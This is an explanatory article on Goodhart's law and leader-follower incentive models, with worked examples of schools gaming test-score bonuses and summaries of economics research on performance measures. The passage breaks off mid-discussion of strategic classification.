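# Rewarding a single measured score: the leader-follower model and the gap between intended and gamed outcomes

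## A leader, a follower and a score

In a leader-follower model, which economists also call a Stackelberg game, one party (the leader) announces a rule, and the other (the follower) responds in whatever way suits it best. Researchers use the model to study pay schemes, bank lending, search rankings and other arrangements in which one party rewards a number that another can change. Often the number stands in for something the leader wants but cannot reward directly, and the follower may find an easier way to raise the number than by supplying what the leader wants.

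Suppose a ministry of education wants children to learn arithmetic. It cannot observe learning, so it offers every school a bonus for each point its average mark rises in a yearly test. A headteacher could respond by giving the weaker pupils extra lessons. She could also have the whole school memorise answers to last year's questions, or suggest that the weakest pupils stay at home on test day. The ministry pays the same bonus per point in every case.

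### The order of play

The ministry is the leader (often called the "principal" or "designer") and the school is the follower (or "agent"). The ministry moves first and publishes its bonus. The school then picks its *best response*, the action that gives it the highest payoff under the announced rule. The payoff covers everything the school cares about: the bonus, minus the money, time and effort spent earning it, plus any satisfaction the staff take in pupils learning arithmetic. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) adopts the usual convention that a follower with several best responses picks the one the leader likes most. This is often a reasonable assumption, because a tiny change in the leader's strategy can break the tie that way.

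Before announcing a bonus, the ministry works out how the school would respond to each one it might offer, then chooses the bonus whose consequences it likes best. A larger bonus will probably lead to more extra lessons but also more memorising. A leader that reasons backwards in this way and commits to the resulting rule is an *anticipating leader*. A *naive leader* sets its rule as if the follower would never game it. The order of play goes back to von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), first published in German in 1934, which describes a duopoly (a market with two sellers) in which one firm moves first and the other responds.

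This works only if the school believes the announcement. Once the year's lessons are over, the ministry might prefer to keep its money, or to pay less to schools it suspects of coaching. A headteacher who expects this will respond to the bonus she thinks she will get rather than the one announced. *Commitment* is the leader's ability to keep to the announced rule even when it would later prefer another. A statute, a contract or a reputation can provide it. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that a player who moves first and can commit does at least as well, across the possible equilibria, as in the same game without a leader.

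To reason backwards, the ministry also has to know what lessons and memorising cost the school, and the school may have reasons to mislead it. Chen and colleagues studied followers who consistently act as if their payoffs were different from their real ones, so that the leader commits to a rule that fits the pretence. They proved that a follower who initially knows nothing about the leader's payoffs can learn the most profitable pretence by trial and error, and that the number of trials stays manageable as the game grows. In the simplest model of a rewarded score, the leader knows the follower's costs.

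### Score, value, real work and gaming

The *score* is the one quantity the leader measures and rewards, here the average mark. The *value* is what the leader wants, here the arithmetic the children know. *Real work* raises both, as extra lessons do. *Gaming* raises the score but leaves the value unchanged or lowers it. Memorising answers does not improve the children's arithmetic, and if it takes time from lessons, the children end the year knowing less than they would have without the bonus.

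Gaming need not involve cheating. A headteacher who moves her best teacher from an untested year to a tested one breaks no rule, though the ministry may well be worse off. The line between gaming and real work is not always clear. Practice on old test papers teaches pupils some arithmetic and some guesswork about the examiners, and people who run such schemes disagree about how much of it to allow. In the model, an activity is real work to the extent that it adds to the value the leader wants, and gaming to the extent that it adds only to the score.

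The school has little reason to sort its options in this way. Setting aside any concern its staff have for learning itself, it compares the money and effort each method takes with how much that method raises the average mark. The ministry hoped to pay for lessons, but its bonus pays for a higher average mark, however the school can most easily raise it.

### Three gaps

Someone who says such a scheme has gone wrong could have any of three complaints in mind, which can differ a good deal in size. Two of them depend on *surplus*, the value achieved minus the follower's costs. Surplus excludes the bonus because the school receives whatever the ministry pays. The *first best* is the outcome with the highest possible surplus, which the two parties could reach if the ministry could reward learning itself.

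In this invented example, all figures are in test points and the ministry can afford only a modest bonus. The average mark rises by 12 points, 8 from learning arithmetic and 4 from memorising answers. The extra lessons cost the school the equivalent of 2 points and the memorising cost it 1, so the surplus, which is learning minus the school's costs, is 5. The ministry had not thought of memorising and had expected 8 points of learning at a cost of 2, a surplus of 6. If it could have paid for learning directly, and paid enough, the school would have taught 16 points' worth of arithmetic at a cost of 8, for a surplus of 8.

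- The *score gap* is the score minus the value achieved, in the same units. Here it is 12 minus 8, or 4 points.
- The *forecast error* is the surplus that the leader expected when it chose the rule, minus the surplus achieved. Here it is 6 minus 5, or 1 point.
- The *lost surplus* is the first-best surplus minus the surplus achieved. Here it is 8 minus 5, or 3 points.

"Wedge" is a convenient word for all three gaps, but using it without saying which one is meant can cause confusion, because a change that closes one gap can leave the others open. If the ministry foresees the memorising and announces the same bonus anyway, its forecast error falls to zero, but the children learn no more than before, the marks still overstate their arithmetic by 4 points, and 3 points of surplus are still lost. If the ministry instead abolishes the bonus, nobody memorises anything and the score gap disappears,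 but the extra lessons also stop, and the lost surplus rises from 3 points to the full 8.

An auditor who shows that marks overstate learning has therefore measured the score gap, but not how much the scheme harmed anyone. Likewise, a ministry's predictions can come true every year even if its scheme is a bad one.

### Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell

Most discussions of the problem draw on three papers from the mid-1970s. The papers come from different fields and, on a close reading, address different gaps.

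In his 1975 essay "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr claimed that organisations routinely reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. One of his examples was the university that hopes for good teaching but promotes its staff for research. The professors' publications are real, but the university gets less teaching than it wanted, so Kerr's complaint is closest to lost surplus.

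Kerr assumed that the organisation really wants B. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, disputed this. They argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do so. Their objection applies to any model with a single value. If the university wants research as well as teaching, some of the apparent lost surplus results from a compromise it chose, and an analyst who counts only teaching as the value will overstate the loss.

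*Problems of monetary management* (1975), by the British economist Charles Goodhart, dealt with British experience under a new system of monetary control. In the wording that Frankel and Kartik (2021) quote in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, he claimed that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", where the pressure is "for control purposes". According to a first-person account of the law's origin, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation and took the quantity of money as an intermediate target. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973 and 1974 would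 explain some of that, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart's claim is about prediction. A central bank chose its target because of a past relationship, and the relationship failed once the bank relied on it. In the terms used above, this is closest to forecast error. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for open research, attributes the version most people now know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern, who reworded the claim in 1997 when writing about examinations. Her sentence is about the measure itself, and a reader could apply it to any of the three gaps.

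*Goodhart's law* also notes, as the popular version of the law does not, that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it. They may change their own conduct to meet it, or fail to intervene when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the result. For example, a ministry that has promised higher marks may make little effort to detect memorised answers. The leader-follower model rules this out by assuming that the leader cares about value and has no separate wish for a good score.

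The American psychologist Donald Campbell made the broadest claim. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), an earlier version of which he presented in 1974, he stated "pessimistic laws" about the indicators that governments use. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to distort the social process it was supposed to track. His discussion of police work includes both kinds of damage. Some police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving them, which corrupted the statistic. They could also raise it through plea bargains, which distorted justice as well as the statistic. A burglar caught in the act got a lighter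 sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, in many cases perhaps ones he had not committed.

Campbell also described an experiment in Texarkana in which outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular items on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests might well be good indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but that they stopped being so once the scores became the goal. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

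None of the three offered a model. According to *Goodhart's law*, the law began as a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Kerr and Campbell collected cases. Their papers do not specify a follower's costs or best response, or a leader who anticipates that response, so readers cannot derive from them how large a distortion to expect or when to expect none. Campbell had noticed, however, that the census and the cost-of-living index seemed fairly resistant to distortion, and he urged his colleagues to find out why.

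Later writers developed two kinds of model. In an *incentive model*, the leader wants the follower to do real work and rewards the score to get it, as the ministry does with its schools. In an *estimation model*, the leader wants to learn a hidden trait of the follower from the score, as a bank does when it reads a borrower's credit record. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat everything the follower does to the score as pure gaming.

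Goodhart returned to the subject almost fifty years after his aside, in Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, where the leader is a statistician. She fits a prediction formula to unaltered historical data and publishes it, and people then alter their own data, at some cost to themselves, to get a more favorable prediction. In the simplest version, the cost depends only on the size of the alteration, and everyone alters their data by the same amount. The statistician can foresee that amount and subtract its effect from every prediction, which makes her predictions as good as they would have been with unaltered data. People still alter their data, because anyone who stopped would face the deduction without the inflation that offsets it. Everyone therefore bears the cost of the alteration and gains nothing from it.

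## The model solved for one score

Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician wanted only accurate predictions, whereas the ministry of education wants its bonus to increase teaching. A small incentive model is enough to work out how large the bonus should be and how much the ministry loses by having to reward marks instead of learning.

Let e stand for the follower's real work and g for its gaming. Each unit of real work produces one unit of value, so V = e. A unit of either activity raises the score by one, so M = e + g. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, uses the same two equations, with different letters, as an example of a performance measure that pays an employee for an action that doesn't benefit the employer. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, discusses a similar case and notes that Feltham and Xie called this kind of action window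 dressing. Much of the mathematics below is based on Feltham and Xie's 1994 paper.

The follower's costs are e²/2 + κg²/2. Because costs rise with the square, each further unit costs more than the last, just as a school can more easily find a first teacher willing to stay an extra hour than a tenth teacher. Gaming costs κ (the Greek letter kappa) times as much as the same amount of real work, so the two cost the same at κ = 1. The leader pays s + bM, a fixed payment s plus b for each unit of score. The leader knows κ, and the score doesn't depend on luck.

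We assume here that the reward rises in a straight line with the score. Many real schemes instead pay a lump sum at a threshold, and Gibbons points out that thresholds also lead to gaming, since a worker who has already passed one has no reason to carry on.

### The best response and the best slope

The follower chooses e and g to make its payoff as large as possible:

payoff = s + b(e + g) − e²/2 − κg²/2

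Each extra unit of real work earns the follower b and has a marginal cost of e, so the follower adds real work until e = b. Each extra unit of gaming also earns b but has a marginal cost of κg, so the follower stops at g = b/κ. The fixed payment affects neither choice.

A larger slope therefore buys more of both activities in an unchanging proportion, with 1/κ units of gaming for every unit of real work. The leader decides how much of this bundle to buy and has no say over what is in it. (With other cost functions, the mix could change as the slope rises.)

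An anticipating leader puts these responses into the formula for surplus:

surplus = b − b²/2 − b²/(2κ) = b − (b²/2)(1 + 1/κ)

The first term is the value, the second is the cost of real work, and the third is the cost of gaming. Value rises in proportion to b while the costs rise with the square of b, so a small bonus is always worth paying but a large one may not be. Surplus peaks where a small increase in b adds as much cost as value. This happens when b(1 + 1/κ) = 1, so the best slope is κ/(κ + 1).

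The leader maximises the surplus rather than its own share of it. Gibbons gives the usual reason, which is that under any other slope, both parties could gain by switching to the surplus-maximising one and adjusting the fixed payment.

At the best slope the surplus is κ/(2(κ + 1)). If the leader could reward value itself, it would pay 1 per unit, and the follower would choose e = 1 and g = 0, for a first-best surplus of 1/2. The leader therefore loses a share 1/(κ + 1) of the first-best surplus. That share is a tenth if gaming costs nine times as much as real work, half if they cost the same, and four fifths if gaming costs a quarter as much.

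### A worked case

A naive leader believes that g will be zero and so chooses b = 1, which would be the right slope if nobody gamed. The table compares the outcomes when κ = 1.

| | First best | Naive leader | Anticipating leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward slope | 1, paid on value | 1, paid on score | 1/2, paid on score |
| Real work, equal to value | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gaming | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Score | 1 | 2 | 1 |
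| Follower's costs | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Surplus | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Score gap | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Forecast error | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Lost surplus | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The naive leader gets exactly the value it hoped for. The follower does one unit of real work, as predicted, but it also does one unit of gaming, which uses up the whole surplus.

The leader who anticipates gaming halves the slope. This halves the real work but cuts the cost of gaming by three quarters, from 1/2 to 1/8. The lost surplus is 1/4. Gaming accounts for only half of this loss, so adding up its cost would miss the other 1/8, which is the surplus from worthwhile real work that the leader chose not to encourage.

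She might also see no sign of trouble in the score. Under the anticipating leader the score is 1, the same as the value in the first best, although the true value is only 1/2. At the best slope the score is exactly 1 for every κ, however easy gaming is. The leader also correctly forecasts a surplus of 1/4, even though that is only half of what was possible.

Correcting the score would remove the score gap but leave the lost surplus at 1/4. At κ = 1 the score is always twice the value, so the leader could make the published score match the value exactly by halving it. But to get the same amount of real work, the leader would then have to pay twice as much per published unit, and the follower would behave just as before.

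Improving a scheme can even widen the score gap. The invented figures for the ministry of education, in which pupils learned 8 points' worth of arithmetic and memorised another 4, fit this model with κ = 2 and b = 1/2 if 16 test points count as one unit. A larger bonus, with the best slope of 2/3, would have raised learning to about 10.7 points' worth and the surplus from 5 points to about 5.3. The score gap would also have risen, from 4 points to about 5.3, so an auditor who judged the ministry by how far marks overstated learning would have rated the better scheme as worse.

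### Who pays for the gaming

The payments determine who bears the loss. Suppose the follower takes part only if it expects at least to break even, and κ is again 1. The naive leader expects a score of 1 and costs of 1/2. It sets the fixed payment at −1/2, in effect an entry fee, so that a follower who did not game would just break even. (Employers rarely charge a fee, but a lower salary can have a similar effect.) The leader expects to keep the whole surplus of 1/2.

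The follower actually produces a score of 2 and collects 2 minus the fee, or 3/2. Its work and gaming cost it 1, so it gains 1/2. The leader pays 3/2 for a value of 1, so it loses 1/2. This leaves the leader a full unit worse off than it expected, which is twice the forecast error. Half of that unit covered the cost of the gaming, and the follower kept the other half.

A leader who anticipates gaming expects a score of 1 and costs of 1/4. It charges a fee of 1/4, pays out 1/4 net of the fee and keeps the surplus of 1/4, while the follower breaks even. The leader now bears the whole loss, including what the follower spends on gaming, because the follower would not take part unless the pay covered that too. In this version of the model, the follower profits from gaming only if the leader fails to expect it.

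Some followers cannot pay a fee or accept a salary cut. Thiele solves the model for such a follower and finds that the best bonus is half as large. In the worked case, the slope falls to 1/4. The leader keeps 1/8 and the follower gets 1/16, so the surplus is 3/16 instead of 1/4. A larger bonus would raise the surplus, but the follower would get all of the increase and some of the leader's share. The leader would hold down the bonus even if gaming were impossible, so this part of the loss is not really due to gaming.

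Economists often object that in models like this one, the leader could sell the enterprise to the follower. As owner, the follower would keep all the value, have no score to game, and choose the first best. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, rules this out because the value may be one manager's contribution to a firm, which the firm cannot separate from its other assets and sell. Similarly, the ministry could hardly sell a school its pupils' knowledge of arithmetic.

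### Gaming and luck

Economists explained weak bonuses by risk before they modelled gaming. In the standard account, which Gibbons summarises, the score depends partly on luck, and a follower who dislikes risk wants extra pay for bearing it. If real work costs e²/2, the best slope is 1/(1 + rσ²), where r measures the follower's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the luck. The best slope in the gaming model, κ/(κ + 1), equals 1/(1 + 1/κ), which is the same formula with 1/κ, the ease of gaming, in place of rσ².

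Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) anticipated this in a footnote to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, remarking that the cost of manipulation can be chosen so that the best incentives are exactly the same as with random error. A researcher who observes only that an employer pays a weak bonus therefore can't tell whether the employer fears gaming or wants to protect its staff from risk. The gap between score and value would help her tell, because in the model with random error the score equals the value on average.

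### Many actions and one angle

Followers usually have more than two options. Suppose there are any number of actions, and taking aᵢ units of action i costs aᵢ²/2. Each unit adds vᵢ to the value and pᵢ to the score. The list v = (v₁, v₂, …) then describes what the leader wants, and p = (p₁, p₂, …) describes what the leader pays for. The total value is V = v·a and the score is M = p·a, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The total cost is |a|²/2, where |a| is the length of a drawn as an arrow.

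The solution follows the same steps as before:

1. The follower adds to each action until its marginal cost equals its marginal reward, so aᵢ = b·pᵢ. What the leader wants does not enter into this choice at all.
2. Surplus is therefore b(v·p) − b²|p|²/2.
3. The best slope is v·p/|p|², which gives a surplus of (v·p)²/(2|p|²).
4. In the first best the follower would choose aᵢ = vᵢ, for a surplus of |v|²/2.
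5. Dividing the achieved surplus by the first-best surplus gives (v·p)²/(|v|²|p|²), which is the squared cosine of the angle between v and p.

The leader loses the rest of the surplus, a share equal to the squared sine of that angle. If the arrows v and p point the same way, it loses nothing. It loses 3 per cent at 10 degrees, a quarter at 30 degrees and half at 45 degrees. At 90 degrees the score is useless for this purpose, and the best slope is zero.

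The model with e and g is a special case. Measuring gaming in units that cost as much as real work gives v = (1, 0) and p = (1, 1/√κ). The angle between v and p is 45 degrees when κ = 1 and 30 degrees when κ = 3, and its squared sine is always 1/(κ + 1), as before.

Gibbons splits the best slope into two factors, which he calls scaling and alignment. Scaling is the length of v divided by the length of p. If the ministry marked its test out of 1,000 instead of 100, p would be ten times as long and the best bonus per mark would be a tenth as large, but nothing else would change. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between v and p. A leader can make up for bad scaling by changing the slope, but not for bad alignment.

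A score should be judged by the actions that rewarding it brings about, not by how closely it has tracked the value in the past. Gibbons credits a 2000 paper by George Baker with showing why. A division's earnings and its parent company's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. Paying the division's manager on earnings would still encourage her to neglect the long term, which the share price reflects and current earnings do not. In the worked case at κ = 1, the score is exactly twice the value at every slope, so the two are perfectly correlated, yet the leader still loses half of the surplus.

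Feltham and Xie, Baker, and Budde each contributed to the angle formula. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde 2006) credits the formula for the surplus to Feltham and Xie, whose more general model allows for several scores and a follower who dislikes risk. With one score that depends partly on luck, the surplus becomes (v·p)²/(2(|p|² + rσ²)), and removing the risk term rσ² gives the formula in step 3. Baker proposed the cosine of the angle as a measure of how well a score fits the leader's aims. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk, and treats many problems in the design of pay schemes as trade-offs between the two. Budde squared Baker's cosine to get the share of first-best surplus that a leader can reach when risk plays no part.

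Budde also showed that the formula depends on the follower's cost function. If actions differ in cost, rescaling their units fixes the formula, as with κ. If doing more of one action changes the cost of another, the angle between v and p no longer gives the loss, and the follower's effort has to be compared with its first-best effort instead. Budde's example has the same v and p as the worked case at κ = 1, but each action lowers the cost of the other. The lost share falls from a half to a quarter, partly because some of the second action is now worth doing to lower the cost of the first. If each action instead raises the cost of the other by the same amount, the lost share rises to two thirds (assuming that the amount of gaming cannot be negative).

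### When a reward draws effort away

Holmstrom and Milgrom focused mostly on actions that compete in this way. In the model with e and g, a larger bonus always brings more real work. They asked what happens when the leader wants two kinds of real work and can measure only one. Their example was a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop teaching creative thinking, curiosity and good writing in favour of the basic skills the tests covered.

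In their model the teacher does some of both kinds of teaching even without a bonus, because people generally take some pleasure in their work. A bonus for test scores raises the time she spends on basic skills, and this makes each hour of other teaching more costly to her, so she does less of it. If luck and risk play no part, the best slope is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of basic-skills teaching and B₂ the value of one more unit of the other kind. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of units of other teaching she gives up for each extra unit of basic skills. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If she gives up half a unit, the best slope is 10 − 4 = 6. If she gives up one and a quarter units, the best slope is zero and the leader should pay a flat salary. The best slope can exceed B₁ if teaching basic skills makes the other kind of teaching easier.

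Nobody in this example games the test. The pupils have the basic skills their scores indicate, and an auditor would find no false scores. The leader loses surplus because the teacher stopped doing work the test doesn't measure, as with Kerr's professors, whose publications were real. The loss can be large even when the two kinds of work don't compete for her time. If the leader values both kinds equally and the score covers only one, v is (1, 1) and p is (1, 0). The angle between them is 45 degrees, and the leader loses half of the first-best surplus, just as it does when gaming is as easy as real work. But the best slope is now 1 instead of 1/2, so a strong bonus doesn't prove that the leader has a good measure.

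Holmstrom and Milgrom also described a case in which the leader should pay no bonus. A homeowner hires a builder and wants both speed, which she can measure, and care, which she can't. A job done without any care is worthless to her. For a flat fee, the builder will work up to a certain number of hours and divide them as she asks, because he has no preference between the two. If she offers any bonus for speed, however small, he puts all his time into speed. A flat fee is therefore the best linear contract, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

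They used this to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do: commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. They conceded that another explanation was plausible, since homeowners often change their plans midway, which would void any agreed deadline. The mathematical result also rests on the strong assumption that the builder's costs depend only on his total hours, however he divides them between the two tasks. If he had even a mild preference for mixing the two, a small bonus for speed would shift only some of his time, and might well be worth paying.

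One remedy they proposed was to divide the work. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught everything else, the school could pay the first by results and the second a salary, and the bonus would not draw anyone away from the second job. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, suggests changing who is hired instead. In his model, firms do best by hiring managers who care more than the firm does about whatever it measures badly. The firm can then offer large bonuses for what it measures well and rely on the manager's preferences to protect the rest. He thinks this may explain why some companies that profess environmental and social goals hire a chief executive who already believes in those goals and tie little of the executive's pay to them.

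## When the gap appears and when it does not

So far the leader has lost surplus because the follower did too much of some kinds of work and too little of others. A follower with only one kind of work can cause the same loss by choosing when to do it.

### What one more hour of work does

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, modelled a follower who accepts a contract, then learns something about the state of the world, and then acts. We can apply his numerical example, which has two equally likely states, to a school. In a foundations term, the class studies ideas that it will need for years but the test barely covers, so an hour of extra lessons adds 10 units to learning and 5 to the score. In an exam-topics term, an hour adds 5 to learning and 10 to the score. The teacher, unlike the ministry, knows which kind of term it is.

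If *a* hours of extra lessons cost the teacher *a*²/2, a reward of *b* per unit of score leads her to give 5*b* hours in a foundations term and 10*b* hours in an exam-topics term. The average surplus is 50*b* − 31.25*b*², which peaks at *b* = 0.8. At that reward, she gives 4 hours in a foundations term and 8 in an exam-topics term, whereas the first best is 10 and 5 hours respectively. She therefore gives more extra lessons in the terms when they are less valuable. The average surplus is 20 instead of 31.25, a loss of 36 per cent, even though all she does is teach.

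For the general formula, choose units so that an hour adds 1 to the value and 1 to the score on average across the states. The best slope is then

b* = (ρσ_Vσ_P + 1)/(σ_P² + 1)

Here σ_V is the standard deviation across states of what an extra hour adds to the value, σ_P is the same for the score, and ρ is the correlation between the two effects. In the example, both standard deviations are 1/3 and ρ is −1, which gives 0.8 again.

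In the first best, the hours worked in each state equal what an hour adds to the value. A follower who doesn't mind risk works b times what an hour adds to the score. Because b is the same number in every state, the leader loses nothing only if the ratio between these two effects is also the same in every state. Otherwise the leader loses a share given by the angle formula, with states in place of actions.

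This result depends on the follower's knowledge. A teacher who couldn't tell the terms apart would give 7.5 hours in each at a slope of 1, and the average surplus would be 28.125. The ministry would do better with her than with the well-informed teacher, who uses what she knows to earn marks.

Baker's condition governs the lost surplus, but the score gap can behave differently, and in the example it changes sign. At the best slope, the value is 40 in both kinds of term, but the score is 20 in a foundations term and 80 in an exam-topics term. The forecast error depends on what the ministry believes. If it thought that every hour added as much to marks as to learning, it would set b = 1 and expect the first-best surplus of 31.25, but it would get 18.75, a forecast error of 12.5.

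All the symbols in the formula describe what one more hour does, and an analyst can't infer them from the past correlation between marks and learning. A high correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good score. The division's earnings rose and fell with its parent company's share price but were still a poor score. Suppose instead an hour adds exactly as much to marks as to learning in every term, but erratic marking adds random error with a standard deviation of 375 to the marks alone. At a slope of 1, the correlation between marks and learning is only about 0.1, yet a teacher who doesn't mind risk gives the first-best hours in every term.

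Baker gives the example of rewarding researchers for patents. A researcher usually knows more than her employer about which of her ideas can be patented and which will make money, and a bonus per patent encourages her to work on those that are easy to patent. Baker also applies the model to sales commissions. A salesperson who earns a share of revenue has a reason to pursue customers who buy a lot at thin margins.

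### When gaming does damage

Some responses to a score waste effort, while others do harm. For example, pupils who stay at home on test day to protect the average mark miss a day of school. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) mentions Virginia Eubanks's study of a child welfare system that scored families for risk. The score counted a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argued that families might avoid these services for fear of a high score.

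We can add harm to the model with e and g by letting each unit of gaming reduce the value by h, so that V = e − hg, where g can't be negative. The follower doesn't bear this damage, so it still chooses e = b and g = b/κ. The surplus becomes

surplus = b(1 − h/κ) − (b²/2)(1 + 1/κ)

and the best slope is (κ − h)/(κ + 1).

Each unit of slope produces one unit of real work and 1/κ units of gaming, which destroy h/κ of value. When h is at least κ, gaming destroys at least as much value as the work creates, so the leader does best not to reward the score.

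This threshold depends on the harm relative to the cost of gaming, so the harm alone does not determine whether a bonus is worth paying. If gaming costs five times as much as real work and each unit of gaming destroys two units of value, the best slope is still 1/2. If gaming costs a fifth as much as real work and each unit destroys only a quarter of a unit of value, no bonus is worth paying.

A naive leader also loses more surplus when gaming does harm. With κ = 1 and h = 1/2, the best slope is 1/4, which gives a surplus of 1/16. A naive leader sets the slope at 1 and gets one unit of work and one of gaming. These produce a value of 1/2 at a cost of 1, so the surplus is −1/2. The forecast error and the lost surplus are both 1, twice the first-best surplus. In general, a slope more than twice the best one gives the two parties less total surplus than no bonus would.

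Once h has passed κ, a leader that pays no bonus has no score gap but loses the whole first-best surplus, like the ministry that abolished its bonus. (This assumes that the follower does nothing without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, who takes some pleasure in her work, would go on teaching.)

### When the follower switches all at once

In these models, a slightly larger bonus leads the follower to do slightly more of each activity, because its costs rise with the square of the amount it does. Suppose instead that the cost per point is constant. The school can raise its average mark by up to 20 points through extra lessons, at a cost of 3 per point, and by up to 10 points through memorising, at a cost of 2 per point. The ministry values each point gained through lessons at 6 and each point gained through memorising at nothing.

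| Reward per point | Score | Value in points | School's costs | Surplus | Lost surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 80 |
| 3.5 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 20 |

At a reward of 2.5 per point, memorising is worthwhile for the school but lessons are not, so the school does as much memorising as it can and no lessons. At 3.5, both are worthwhile, and the school does as much as it can of each. The first best is 20 points of lessons and no memorising, which gives a surplus of 60.

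With smooth costs, a leader who fears gaming should reduce the bonus. Here, reducing it from 3.5 to 2.5 would end the lessons but leave the memorising unchanged. A ministry that tried a bonus of 2.5 in a few schools would see marks rise without any gain in learning. It would probably abandon the scheme, although it should raise the bonus instead.

The smaller bonus loses four times as much surplus as the larger one, but neither the score gap nor the forecast error reflects this difference. The score gap is 10 points under both bonuses. A ministry that had never thought of memorising would expect no response at 2.5 and a surplus of 60 at 3.5, so its forecast error would be 20 in both cases.

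The larger bonus is worth paying only if a point of learning is worth more than 4, because the school spends 80 to produce 20 points. The lessons alone cost 3 a point. If a point is worth between 3 and 4, the school should give the lessons but offer no bonus for marks.

If we swap the two costs, the problem disappears. When lessons cost 2 a point and memorising costs 3, a reward of 2.5 a point leads the school to provide all 20 points of lessons and no memorising. The school could still game the score, but memorising would cost it more than the reward.

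The same can happen with smooth costs. In the model with e and g, the first unit of gaming costs almost nothing, so any bonus leads to some gaming. But suppose a headteacher's conscience, or her fear of losing her job, adds a cost of c to each unit of gaming. She then doesn't game at all until b exceeds c. If c is 1 or more, even a naive leader who sets the slope at 1 gets the first best, and all three gaps are zero.

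Followers may also switch abruptly when the leader sets a pass mark. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), applicants improve, manipulate or do nothing, depending on where they start relative to the pass mark. Some applicants could guarantee a pass by improving but choose to manipulate, even though it may fail, because it takes less effort.

### Which efforts a rule can bring about

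A follower with constant costs will never work if gaming costs less than work and the ways to game never run out. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) points out that much of the research on strategic followers assumes they can only game. Kleinberg and Raghavan also allowed for useful effort, and asked when a leader could induce it by combining several measurements into one score.

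The main example is a teacher who grades a course on a test and homework. A student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework.

The student would cheat if only the test counted and copy if only the homework counted. But to match what an hour of study does for both, he would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so he does best to study if each counts for half of the grade. If points rise linearly with effort, any weight on the test from one third to two thirds makes study the best choice. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour instead of 3, he could match an hour of study in a total of 48 minutes, and no weighting would persuade him to study.

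Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this comparison determines, in general, whether a rule that rewards higher measurements can bring about the desired effort. If a follower can replace an hour of the desired effort with less than an hour of other effort without lowering any measurement, no such rule will work. If the follower can't, a weighted sum of the measurements will work, so a more complicated formula can't induce any effort that a weighted sum couldn't. The right weights depend on how much effort the follower has available and how quickly its returns diminish, but whether such weights exist does not.

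They suggest that a review website could apply the same idea. A restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both good reviews and customers who check in. The website may therefore want to count both.

With only one measurement, the leader can bring about only the action that raises it fastest per hour. This is a much harsher result than in the model with e and g, where even an easily gamed score produced some real work. The results differ because Kleinberg and Raghavan's student finds the tenth hour of cheating as easy as the first, so he has no reason to mix cheating with study. That assumption fits a student who can copy homework all term, but not a school that coaches its pupils on old tests, because the school will eventually run out of them. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for more general effort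 costs, and for followers who don't fully understand the rule.

The student spends all his effort under any grading scheme, so the only surplus the teacher loses is what that effort could have achieved elsewhere. If she wants a particular mix of efforts, she can quickly compute whether any weights will produce it. Finding the best mix she can produce is computationally hard in general, but not if she accepts only a few kinds of effort.

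### Telling improvement from gaming

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the leader knows what each kind of effort does. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, asked what it would take to find this out. In their main example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, which anyone can help to write. Suppose the company's records show that people who contribute more are better engineers. Contributing may have made them better, or good engineers may simply like to contribute. Rewarding contributions will make applicants more skilled in the first case, but in the second they will only contribute more.

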